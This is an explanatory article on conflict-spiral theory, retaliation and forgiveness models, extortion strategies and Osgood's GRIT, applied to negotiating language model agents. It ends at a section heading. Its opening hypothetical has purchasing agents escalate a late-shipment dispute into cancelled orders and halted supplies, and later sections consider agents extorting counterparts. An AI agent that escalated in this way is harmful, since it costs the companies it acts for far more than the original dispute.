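# Conflict Spirals Between Language Model Agents and Unilateral De-escalation

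## What conflict-spiral theory says and predicts

A conflict spiral is a sequence in which each side's hostile act provokes an equal or harsher reply, so the hostility sustains itself. Psychologists and political scientists developed the idea to explain strikes, feuds, arms races and wars, including some between parties that had little to fight about at first. The idea is now relevant to AI programs too, because companies and individuals use them to bargain, buy and schedule, and the programs deal with one another.

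Suppose a manufacturer, Acme, uses an AI agent to buy parts, and a supplier, Bolt, uses another to sell them. A shipment arrives two days late, and Acme's agent withholds a tenth of the payment. Bolt's agent responds by demanding advance payment for the next order. Acme's agent cancels that order and threatens to claim damages. Bolt's agent then stops all shipments to Acme, including parts that weren't in dispute. Each action looks defensible as a response to the one before it, but the two companies have now lost far more than the late shipment cost.

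Both programs in this invented case are language model agents. A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from text to produce text. It becomes an agent when someone sets it up to pursue a goal over many steps by sending messages or taking actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes trading agents that negotiate on market platforms and personal assistants that arrange appointments between their users. Two such agents will meet repeatedly if their owners have a standing contract or use the same platform, and their aims clash wherever their owners' interests do. Scarcity can also bring agents into conflict. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) finds competition among agents that draw on limited resources, and lists adaptive retaliation among the behaviours researchers have observed.

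### How competition breeds competition

The names Acme and Bolt come from the social psychologist Morton Deutsch, whose address *Conflicts: Productive and Destructive* (1969) is one of the main sources of the theory. Deutsch distinguished conflict, which exists whenever activities are incompatible, from the narrower case of competition, in which one party's chance of reaching its goal falls as the other's rises. Two parents who disagree about how to treat their son's mosquito bites are in conflict, but they are not competing, because they want the same thing. How a conflict develops therefore depends largely on whether the parties treat it as a joint problem or as a contest.

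Once they treat it as a contest, they stop trusting what the other side tells them and use their own messages to mislead or intimidate. They come to think that one side must impose the solution. Suspicion makes ordinary rules of conduct seem not to apply to the opponent, so they feel free to do things that the opponent finds outrageous. Most importantly, these effects are also causes. Deutsch wrote that coercion, threat and deception "result from and result in a competitive orientation".

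Deutsch later called this pattern the "crude law of social relations": the typical effects of a type of relationship also tend to bring about that type of relationship. Coleman (2018), in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, reports that Deutsch arrived at it after nearly a decade of laboratory studies of conflict at Columbia University. Earlier experiments with psychology students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had shown him how strongly the type of relationship shapes a dispute. Some groups competed for grades on a curve, while in others every member received the group's average grade. When disagreements arose, students graded on a curve tended to treat them as struggles to win and often went on the attack, whereas students who shared a grade tended to treat them as problems to solve together. The law is "crude" because the effects did not appear every time.

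Cooperation also breeds cooperation, but Deutsch thought it was easier to move toward competition. Broken trust turns into suspicion more readily than disproved suspicion turns into trust, and when one side cooperates while the other competes, both are more likely to end up competing than cooperating. Acting kindly first may therefore fail to end a spiral.

Biased perception and commitment also feed the escalation. Each party sees its own acts as better intentioned and more legitimate than the other's, so Acme is astonished by the force of Bolt's reply and feels obliged to answer it. Commitment builds as people who have acted harshly or sacrificed a lot adjust their beliefs to justify what they did. Deutsch's example was the American war in Vietnam, where each small increase in involvement became a reason for the next. Shared memberships, rules for handling disputes and an awareness of the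 harm escalation would do can all limit a conflict.

### The conflict spiral and the aggressor-defender model

Not every escalation has this circular form. Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin, also social psychologists, compare the conflict-spiral model with a simpler one, the aggressor-defender model, in which one party sees a chance to change the existing state of affairs and the other resists. Carnegie Mellon University's *Three Conflict Escalation Models* (2011) diagrams this mechanism under the name "contender-defender". One party uses heavier tactics, the other does not yield, and the first party then uses even heavier tactics. The defender may fight hard, but the aggressor drives the escalation.

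*Social Conflict* (Pruitt, 2007) defines escalation as a party's move to heavier tactics than it used before, and a conflict spiral as a series in which each side's escalation responds to the other's latest one. Its example is a Kentucky coal mine where miners held 27 unauthorised strikes between 1978 and 1980. Management fired miners and took the union to court, and 115 miners spent a night in jail. Each hostile act gave the other side another grievance. The strikes continued, and bomb threats, sabotage and theft followed.

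Pruitt notes that most escalations die down fairly quickly. Those that persist tend to have two features. The first is one-sided vision, in which each party believes it is only defending itself. When asked whether the United States and Russia were in an arms race, Ronald Reagan replied that "they are racing and we are simply trying to keep up". The second is structural change. As a conflict escalates, hostile attitudes harden into group norms, militant leaders emerge and neutral parties take sides, and these changes cause further escalation.

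Because of one-sided vision, both parties in a spiral may sincerely describe an aggressor and a defender. Their accounts therefore cannot show which model fits, and someone has to look at the sequence of moves to find out.

### When a concession calms and when it invites more

In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) drew a related contrast between two explanations of war. In the spiral model, two states could bridge their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility, and their threats confirm each other's fears. In the model behind deterrence theory, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, perhaps because it mistook their offers of compromise for weakness. Jervis associated the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, but warned that the models only approximate the wars that inspired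 them.

The two models give opposite advice. If a spiral is under way, punishment makes the other side more belligerent and conciliation calms it. If the opponent is an aggressor, conciliation teaches it that pressure works, and it asks for more. How well a conciliatory agent does therefore depends on its opponent, and Jervis thought that most disputes between supporters of the two models came from different views of the opponent's intentions.

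According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), concessions are riskier when the other side has large undeclared aims and knows it, when its claim is illegitimate, when it is strong enough to assume that its threats produced the concession, and when the thing conceded adds to its power. Acme's agent could release the withheld payment without strengthening Bolt much for the next dispute, but giving Bolt's agent control over Acme's ordering system would strengthen Bolt much more. The notes add that some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors, and that conciliation may be safer with them.

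Because an opponent's intentions are hard to establish, Jervis wanted policies that combined firmness with credible reassurance and would not fail disastrously if the guess about the opponent was wrong. The psychologist Charles Osgood had already proposed one such plan, Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction (GRIT). A party following GRIT announces and makes small conciliatory moves that invite a reply, and keeps its defences while it waits.

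### The prisoner's dilemma

Experimenters often reduce these choices to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The usual payoffs are those in Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The table gives the first player's points, then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
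| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated, or 10 points instead of 30 over ten rounds.

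Under the same payoffs, a player who cooperates once during a run of mutual defection loses 1 point and gives the other player 4 extra. If the other player responds by cooperating and both continue, each gains 2 points more per round than under mutual defection, so a single round of mutual cooperation more than makes up for the lost point. If the first player keeps cooperating and the other never does, the defector leads 50 to 0 after ten rounds. This second outcome is called exploitation, which means benefiting from another party's conciliatory moves without returning them.

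The repeated game can show retaliation and forgiveness, but it leaves out much of the theory. Players have only two moves, so they cannot answer a defection with anything worse than a defection. Their moves alone also do not show what they believed about each other's motives. Evidence on both points has to come from negotiations and simulated crises, which allow a wider range of actions.

### Five predictions

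The theory yields five predictions that an experiment on language model agents could confirm or refute.

1. **Each side matches or exceeds the other's hostile acts.** There is evidence of this among people. Obaidi, Bergh and Dovidio (2025), in *Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism*, combined experiments with a study over time in Denmark and found reciprocal violent intentions between majority and minority groups. The prediction has a limit, however. Bartos and Wehr, in *Escalation and Deescalation*, review conflicting findings on retaliation and conclude that weak force tends to provoke it while overpowering force tends to produce submission, at least for a time. A fair test therefore needs two agents of roughly equal strength.

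2. **Tactics grow harsher over time.** Exact matching could produce a steady feud that never gets worse, so this does not follow from the first prediction alone. Pruitt's sequence runs from requests to demands, then to angry statements and threats. The course outline *Social Conflict: Escalation*, from the University of Oregon, adds that issues multiply and that the aim shifts from doing well to winning, and from winning to hurting the other party.

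3. **Each side reads the other's acts as intended harm.** With agents, the place to look is the reasoning they write before they act. This prediction holds for some spirals only. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals* (2018), distinguishes spirals that grow from misreading the other side's interests from those that grow from a mistaken faith in threats, and from a third type in which nobody misperceives anything: each state knows that its defences threaten the other and sees no other way to be safe. Two agents could escalate against each other without either attributing malice.

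4. **The conflict outlasts its cause.** Deutsch observed that destructive conflicts often continue after their initiating causes "have become irrelevant or have been forgotten". An experimenter can settle the original issue partway through, for instance by supplying enough of a scarce resource for both agents, and see whether the hostile moves go on.

5. **A conciliatory move can break the spiral before the other side has matched it.** Bartos and Wehr give the Sicilian vendetta as a case of mutual retaliation that cannot end until somebody takes the first step. The word "can" matters, given Deutsch's view that cooperation met by competition usually gives way. On this point the spiral and deterrence models part most clearly, because an aggressor should respond to the same move with a larger demand.

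Whether these predictions hold for language model agents is an open question. Several of the human mechanisms involve pride, stress or loyalty to a group, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses language models as subjects in conflict research, cautions that their behaviour reflects training data, model architecture, instructions and prompts. An agent might reproduce a spiral because its training text contains many of them. The damage to companies that rely on the agent would be the same, but the spiral might need a different remedy.

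### Level of hostility and response pattern

A conflict spiral requires agents to react to each other's hostility, so a high average level of hostility is not enough to establish one. Two copies of an agent that defects in 70 per cent of rounds, whatever the other player has just done, will defect often, but a conciliatory move would not change how either behaves. A second kind of agent defects after 95 per cent of the other player's defections and after only 5 per cent of its cooperative moves. With a peaceful partner, it defects far less often than the first agent. However, two copies of it can fall into long runs of mutual defection after a single defection, and a well-timed cooperative move can end such a run.

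These agents differ in their response pattern, meaning how an agent's next move depends on the other side's last moves. In the simplest case, this can be measured as the rate of defection after the other player defects minus the rate after the other player cooperates. The difference is zero for the first agent and 90 percentage points for the second. Bartos and Wehr make the same distinction between unilateral escalation, which originates within a party, and reciprocated escalation, which originates in its opponent. Pruitt and Nowak (2014), in *Attractor landscapes and reaction functions in escalation and de-escalation*, link the stability of more and less escalated states to the shape and position of each party's "reaction function". Response patterns are harder to measure when agents have a richer set of actions, but still feasible to measure. For example, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*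 (2026) reports how often speakers in a dispute return a competitive remark separately from how often they escalate.

Even a clear correlation between the two sides' hostility does not prove that they are in a spiral. Both may be reacting to the same shortage, or each may be continuing its own earlier behaviour. Jervis judged that the threats the United States and Japan exchanged through the 1930s mostly revealed aims that were incompatible from the start, even though tension rose step by step as it would in a spiral.

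The timing of hostile acts can help show whether each side is reacting to the other. *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians* (2024) tracked foreign governments' hostile statements and attacks on civilians by the Islamic State group (ISIS). Statements followed attacks, as expected, but attacks also tended to follow statements. The study then applied Granger tests, which check whether one side's past acts improve a forecast of the other's behaviour over a forecast based only on the other's own past. Historical records allow little more than that. With language model agents, a researcher can rerun the same encounter many times, change one hostile move to a conciliatory one, and compare the replies.

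## Models of retaliation, error and forgiveness

Whether a quarrel grows or dies down depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began putting this idea into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Later work on the prisoner's dilemma added mistakes, forgiveness and opponents who exploit forgiveness.

### Richardson's equations

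Richardson's model follows two countries' levels of arms, x and y, over time:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The left side of each equation is the speed at which one country's arms are growing. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* define the terms on the right:

- **k and l** are "defence coefficients", which measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms.
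- **α and β** measure how much the fatigue and expense of its own arms hold each country back.
- **g and h** are grievances. They are positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one.

If y stays fixed, the first country stops adding arms when αx = ky + g, so one extra unit of y eventually raises x by k/α. Similarly, one extra unit of x raises y by l/β. An extra unit of y therefore leads, through x, to a further kl/αβ units of y. When αβ > kl, this is less than one unit, so each round adds less than the last and the two countries reach a balance. When αβ < kl, each round adds more than the last and hostility grows.

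The exact solution gives the same result. Distances from the balance point change as e^(λt), where λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0. This equation has two real roots, whose sum is −(α + β) and whose product is αβ − kl. If αβ is larger than kl, both roots are negative and every disturbance fades, but if αβ is smaller, one root is positive and the disturbance grows.

The grievances g and h do not appear in this condition. They determine where the balance point lies, but whether the countries return to it depends on their reactions. Two contented countries can still race if they react strongly and start above the balance point. Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness for aggressive intent. In the terms used above for agents, g and h are part of an agent's level of hostility, and k and l are part of its response pattern.

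In a simpler version, the parties take turns. Suppose the first hostile act has size 10, and each reply is a fixed multiple of the act before it.

| | Opening act | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both return 1.2 times what they receive | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| Both return 0.8 times | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| One returns 1.5 times, the other 0.6 times | 10 | 15 | 9 | 13.5 | 8.1 |

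In the last row, one party always hits back harder than it was hit, yet the conflict still fades because each full exchange multiplies its severity by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A single restrained party can therefore end a spiral even if the other side keeps retaliating at the same rate. But the restrained party takes more harm than it returns, receiving 15 and returning 9, then receiving 13.5 and returning 8.1.

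Richardson tested his equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The yearly increases were £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. When he plotted these increases against total spending, the points lay close to a straight line that reached zero growth at about £195 million. He interpreted this as the level of spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. The 1909 budgets were slightly above it.

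The fit is striking, but it rests on four points, and other processes could produce the same curve. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that spending also grows exponentially if each country's arms industry pushes it up, or if both countries are responding to a third. Surveys of later studies have found little evidence that stable equations of this kind describe military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

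Richardson said that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Researchers have since made them more realistic. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026), for example, adds time lags, reactions that are not proportional to their cause, and limits on aggression. But the original version suits parties that follow a fixed rule, such as tit-for-tat, the best-known fixed rule for conflict.

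### How one mistake echoes

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the other player's last move. It returns exactly 1.0 times what it receives, which is the border between Richardson's two cases, so a disturbance between two such players neither grows nor fades.

That matters as soon as there is noise, meaning errors that change a player's intended move or cause the other player to misread it. For example, an agent might approve a payment that fails because a server is down. In the game below, both players follow tit-for-tat, and player A defects by mistake in round 2.

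| Round | Player A | Player B | Points for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

In round 3, B retaliates for the mistake. In round 4, A retaliates for B's retaliation, and the cycle continues indefinitely. Each player now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Experimenters have seen the same cycle between language models, as a later section describes.

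Only another error can stop the alternation, and it may make things worse. In round 6, A is supposed to defect and B to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, both players go back to cooperating. If B defects by mistake, each player keeps copying the other's defection until another error occurs.

If errors are rare and equally likely for either player, an error during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts an echo. An error during an echo leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection equally often. Either player's error ends any of these three conditions, so each lasts equally long on average. Every second condition is an echo, so the game spends half its rounds in echoes, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. The long-run average is therefore ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a round. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners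 / The Logic of Contrition*, give the same result as the average of the four payoffs, (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4.

Making errors rarer does not raise this figure, because the errors that end feuds become rarer along with the errors that start them. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the performance of tit-for-tat falls drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. But this result applies to long games. If each player errs once in 1,000 moves, the first error arrives after about 500 rounds on average, and about 96 per cent of 20-round games contain no errors. Two tit-for-tat agents could therefore look peaceful in a short test and still fall into feuds over a long contract.

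Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that noise also lowered cooperation among people when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat.

### How much forgiveness is safe

The obvious remedy is to forgive some defections. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with some probability q after the other player defects. Boerlijst and his co-authors set q at one third, so the player retaliates against two defections in three on average. Between two such players, a mistaken defection provokes an average of two more (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + ...) before cooperation resumes. If each player errs in 1 per cent of its moves, both average about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 under plain tit-for-tat.

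More forgiveness would end echoes of retaliation sooner, but it would also make defection advantageous. Molander found that a player can add some generosity without becoming exploitable, and a short calculation gives the limit.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a generous player can forgive up to one defection in three without giving its opponent a reason to defect. If an opponent who has been cooperating defects once, it earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the opponent cooperates again. The generous player forgives the defection with probability q, in which case the opponent earns its usual 3 points. Otherwise the generous player defects and the opponent earns nothing. The opponent's expected loss in that round is therefore 3(1 − q), which is at least as large as its gain when q is at most one third.

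A constant defector provides a check on the result. Against a player who forgives one third of the time, it earns 5 points in a third of the rounds and 1 point in the rest, an average of about 2.33. It would earn 3 by cooperating. The forgiving player earns 0 in a third of the rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of about 0.67. It would earn 1 by always defecting, so it loses a third of a point per round by forgiving for as long as the defector persists.

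An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating can exploit a forgiving player more effectively than one who always defects, because each cooperative move restores the player's full cooperation before the next defection. Constant defection becomes as profitable as cooperation only when q reaches one half. If q is 0.4, the alternating opponent averages 3.1 points and the constant defector only 2.6. A designer who tested a forgiving agent only against constant defectors would therefore set its forgiveness too high.

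The one-third limit is safe only in the sense that the opponent gains nothing by defecting; the forgiving player still loses points if the opponent defects anyway. At exactly one third, an alternating opponent earns 3 points a round, the same as by cooperating, so it has no reason to stop, while the forgiving player averages about 2.17. Forgiving slightly less often gives the opponent a reason to cooperate.

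The calculation also assumes that the next round is certain. If another round follows only with probability w, the expected loss shrinks to 3w(1 − q), and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3w). A player can then safely forgive about 26 per cent of defections at w = 0.9 and none at w = 2/3. An agent can therefore safely forgive a larger share of defections when it is more likely to meet its counterpart again. A later section uses the limit to work out how far apart an agent should space its concessions.

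### Accepting punishment

A generous player forgives deliberate defections along with mistakes, because it cannot tell them apart. A contrite tit-for-tat player instead keeps track of who is in the wrong. Each player has a good or bad "standing", an idea that Boerlijst and his co-authors trace to the economist Robert Sugden. A player who defects without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing who defects against one in bad standing stays in good standing. The contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not.

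Suppose contrite player A defects by mistake. In the next round, A cooperates and B defects, which B may do without losing its standing. By accepting this punishment, A regains its good standing, and both players cooperate from then on. Each has scored 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6. A constant defector can exploit a contrite player only in the first round, since the defector never recovers its standing. For errors of this kind, contrition restores cooperation faster than generosity does, and it loses fewer points to an exploiter.

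It fails when the error lies in perception. Suppose A cooperates but B wrongly records a defection. B punishes A and believes the punishment is justified. A knows it cooperated, so it sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates, which B sees as a new offence. The two players are back in the tit-for-tat echo, at 2.5 points a round, and each considers itself the injured party. A single disagreement about the record has produced Pruitt's one-sided vision without any pride or anger. For two agents with separate logs of a late delivery, a shared record that both accept might help more than a change of strategy.

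Another rule, called Pavlov or "win-stay, lose-shift", recovers from both kinds of error. A Pavlov player cooperates whenever the two players made the same move in the previous round. After one mistaken defection both players defect once, and then both cooperate. But against a constant defector, a Pavlov player cooperates every second round, so the defector averages 3 points, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation.

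The best remedy depends on the other players. In the tournaments and simulations of *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective when they had. An agent dealing with unfamiliar counterparts is closer to the situation that favours generosity, because it cannot assume that they will admit their errors or recognise its contrition.

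### Extortion

The one-in-three limit protects a player who keeps to a fixed rule. A player who keeps adjusting its behaviour to earn more points faces a different danger. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can tie the two players' long-run scores together, whatever the other does. An extortioner uses this to take a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain over mutual defection, which is worth 1 point a round. With a multiple of three, the scores obey

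extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1).

The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. In one version, it cooperates with the following probabilities:

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13, about 85% |
| Extortioner cooperated, opponent defected | 1/2 |
| Extortioner defected, opponent cooperated | 7/26, about 27% |
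| Both defected | 0 |

If the opponent cooperates in every round, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner averages about 3.73 points and the opponent about 1.91. The opponent earns less than it would under mutual cooperation, but 1.91 is the most it can earn against this player. Any change in the opponent's strategy that raises its own score by 0.1 raises the extortioner's by 0.3.

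An opponent that makes small changes and keeps those that earn more will therefore learn to give in. Press and Dyson simulated this with a multiple of five. In every run, the adapting player ended at full cooperation, with about 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. An AI agent whose developer repeatedly retrains it on the points it earned would be in a similar position, since it could not tell from its score that a different opponent, or the same one under pressure, might offer a fairer deal.

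A player who realises that the extortioner has a strategy and might change it can also refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, in the hope that the extortioner will lower its demand. Refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner's rule is fixed. In his essay *At Lunch with Freeman Dyson*, Press notes that two extortioners facing each other both end up with the payoff for mutual defection, because each can gain several times as much above that payoff as the other only if both gain nothing.

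Fixed rules of reciprocity resist extortion much better. When the extortioner above meets a tit-for-tat player, both eventually defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again and each earns 1 point a round. Against a generous tit-for-tat player who forgives one third of defections, the extortioner averages about 2.62 points and the generous player about 1.54. The generous player does badly, but the extortioner would have earned 3 by cooperating. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) calls a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner's own score against it falls as the extortioner demands more, and identifies classes of such strategies. An extortioner that learns to maximize its own score eventually does best by offering an unbending player an equal split.

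In experiments, people have both resisted extortion and given in to it. Chen and Fu cite studies in which people refused to cooperate fully with extortionate computer players, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the extortioner's even more. But in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. One plausible reason for the difference is that people see little point in punishing a machine if they don't expect it to change its behaviour. If so, extortion may be easier for an agent that its counterparts recognise as a program than for a person.

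Competition among many players weakens extortion. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) models populations in which successful strategies spread, and finds that extortioners do not last in large populations because they do poorly against one another. Generous strategies take over instead. In the smallest possible population, of two, only beating the opponent matters, so extortion can persist. A buyer's agent tied to a single supplier is closer to the population of two than to the large one, so it may still face extortion.

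### What the models leave out

Because the prisoner's dilemma has no move harsher than defection, the error echo can go on forever but cannot get worse. Players also can only forgive fully or not at all, whereas Bolt's agent in the earlier example could respond to a withheld tenth of a payment by holding back a smaller sum, which would be both firm and conciliatory. Richardson's equations have degrees of hostility, but the parties in them make no choices. A complete account of escalating agents would need to include both choice and degrees of hostility.

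Uncertainty about aims is a more serious gap, because the limit on forgiveness depends on the opponent's payoffs. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 points to 5.5, the gain from one defection rises from 2 to 2.5, and the limit drops from one third to one sixth. An agent rarely knows what its counterpart's owner stands to gain, so it cannot calculate the limit precisely. If the other side wants to drive its rival out of business, the payoffs may not form a prisoner's dilemma. The models give both players the same known payoffs, so they leave out Jervis's problem of telling a frightened opponent from an aggressive one.

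Players in the standard prisoner's dilemma move at the same time, whereas agents that exchange messages take turns. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied a noisy version of the game with turns and found three stable outcomes. Two were uncooperative, including one in which all players always defect. The third was a cooperative mixture of strategies led by one named Forgiver. Forgiveness remained useful when players took turns, but it did not guarantee cooperation.

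Finally, the players in these models cannot talk. A contrite player can show regret only by cooperating while the other punishes it, but a language model agent can write that a payment failed by accident and will arrive tomorrow. That message could stop an echo before the first retaliation, but an exploiter could also excuse every defection this way without losing anything. In the evolutionary model in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, players can apologise at a cost, and forgiveness can survive if the apologies are sincere. An agent that sends compensation with its explanation gives its counterpart better evidence of a mistake than one that only explains.

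## Unilateral conciliation among people: the GRIT strategy and its tests

A party that follows Charles Osgood's GRIT strategy explains its friendly moves in advance, whereas a generous tit-for-tat player forgives some defections without giving a reason.

Osgood set out GRIT in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He saw the US-Soviet arms race as a spiral, and he thought negotiation alone was unlikely to end it because each government was waiting for the other to concede first. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his description of GRIT as "an arms race in reverse". He also called it "more like courtship than marriage", since the two sides would watch each other, sometimes leading and sometimes following, rather than move in unison.

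### Osgood's rules

Eight rules form the core of the strategy.

1. **Announce the plan.** Before its first move, the initiator states publicly that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps. Without this statement, the opponent may dismiss a single friendly act as a trick.
2. **Announce each step.** The initiator describes each step before taking it. The opponent then knows what to look for, and has less reason to think that its own pressure forced the concession.
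3. **Carry out each step as announced.** The initiator keeps to its schedule even if the opponent has not replied. Every promise it keeps makes the next one easier to believe.
4. **Invite a reply, but do not demand one.** A demand turns the step into an offer that the opponent must accept or refuse, and accepting can look like submission. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, likewise wrote that an initiative urges the enemy to "do likewise" but does not insist on it.
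5. **Make each step verifiable.** The opponent has no reason to take the initiator's word, so it has to be able to check. Closing a base that satellites can photograph is therefore more useful than ending a secret research project.
6. **Keep the power to retaliate.** No step may leave the initiator unable to defend itself. This limits what an exploiter can take, and it also shows that the initiator is not conceding out of helplessness.
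7. **Answer attacks in proportion.** If the opponent attacks, the initiator responds at the same level and then returns to the plan. Ignoring the attack would reward it, and a harsher response could restart the spiral.
8. **Enlarge the steps as the opponent returns them.** The initiator takes bigger risks only as it gets evidence that the opponent will not abuse them.

Osgood also wanted the initiator to keep going for a considerable time even if the opponent did not respond. This is compatible with the eighth rule if the unanswered steps stay small. The steps should also vary, from cultural and scientific exchanges to economic and military measures, so that a run of concessions does not seriously weaken the initiator in any one area. The opponent should not be able to predict the area of the next step before the initiator announces it. By 1980 Osgood had expanded the list to ten criteria,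 which, according to the nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood, put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator.

Acme's purchasing manager could write to Bolt that Acme wants to end their dispute and will take several steps over the next two months. On Monday it will release a quarter of the money it withheld, which Bolt can confirm with its bank. Acme would welcome a similar step but does not require one. If Bolt resumes some shipments, Acme releases the rest of the money and drops its claim for damages. If Bolt takes the money and cancels another shipment, Acme cancels an order of about the same value, and a few weeks later it offers another small step.

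Tit-for-tat has no equivalent of that first letter, so two players who follow it cannot end a run of mutual defection on purpose.

### Laboratory tests

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, ran several of the main experiments. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 people, half of them women, play against a simulated player that followed this script:

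| | First block (10 trials) | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control group** | Cooperates half the time | Cooperates half the time | Always cooperates |
| **GRIT group** | Cooperates half the time | Announces and carries out conciliatory moves, with some retaliation | Always cooperates |

Some subjects chose before the simulated player on each trial, some at the same time, and some after it. Those who chose after it provide the hardest test of GRIT, because they knew when it had cooperated and could exploit it with no uncertainty about the result. In the control group, these subjects cooperated less than the others, which suggests that they noticed the opportunity.

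GRIT nevertheless produced more cooperation than the control script in all three orders of play, including this one. The difference lasted into the third block, when the simulated player no longer punished exploitation.

This design cannot show why GRIT worked, because the GRIT player both explained itself and behaved differently from the control player. *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) reports a better comparison, in which 87 people, classified as cooperators or competitors, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated player. After ten rounds of cooperating half the time, the simulated player switched for ten rounds to GRIT, tit-for-tat, or constant cooperation without an explanation. Only GRIT drew a cooperative response, from competitors as well as cooperators.

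The competitors also rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. Some of them may have defected because they expected to be cheated. If so, announcing a promise and keeping it would address the cause of their behaviour. In the final ten rounds, when the simulated player always cooperated, the competitors still cooperated somewhat less than the others.

Two further experiments varied single elements of the strategy. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) tested the messages. Eighty people played a version of the game with six levels of choice, framed as an arms race, against a simulated player that used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT produced more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with communication produced the most. Communication also made subjects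 less likely to deceive the GRIT player.

But Betz's subjects took advantage of the GRIT player more often than of the tit-for-tat player, and Betz suggested that the strategy might need changes to prevent this. Adding tit-for-tat to GRIT, an obvious change to try, gave no advantage over standard GRIT in a later experiment with 120 people and the same kind of six-choice game.

The other element was proportionate retaliation. *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) reports an experiment in which 60 women threatened a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When a subject carried out the threat, the opponent responded with a penalty of 0, 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on her group. It then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, subjects who had received an equal ten-point penalty cooperated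 more than those who had received five or 20. The effect faded when the opponent did not retaliate when exploited. An initiator's earlier conduct therefore affects how people receive its first conciliatory move, although a reputation for firmness may not last if the initiator stops responding to exploitation.

These experiments support the prediction that an announced conciliatory move can draw cooperation before the other side has matched it. But an opponent that cooperates half the time is less hostile than a bitter enemy, and nobody in the experiments had a grievance like those in the Kentucky coal mine. A game of 30 rounds also gives an exploiter little time to learn how much an initiator will tolerate.

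### Kennedy, Sadat and Gorbachev

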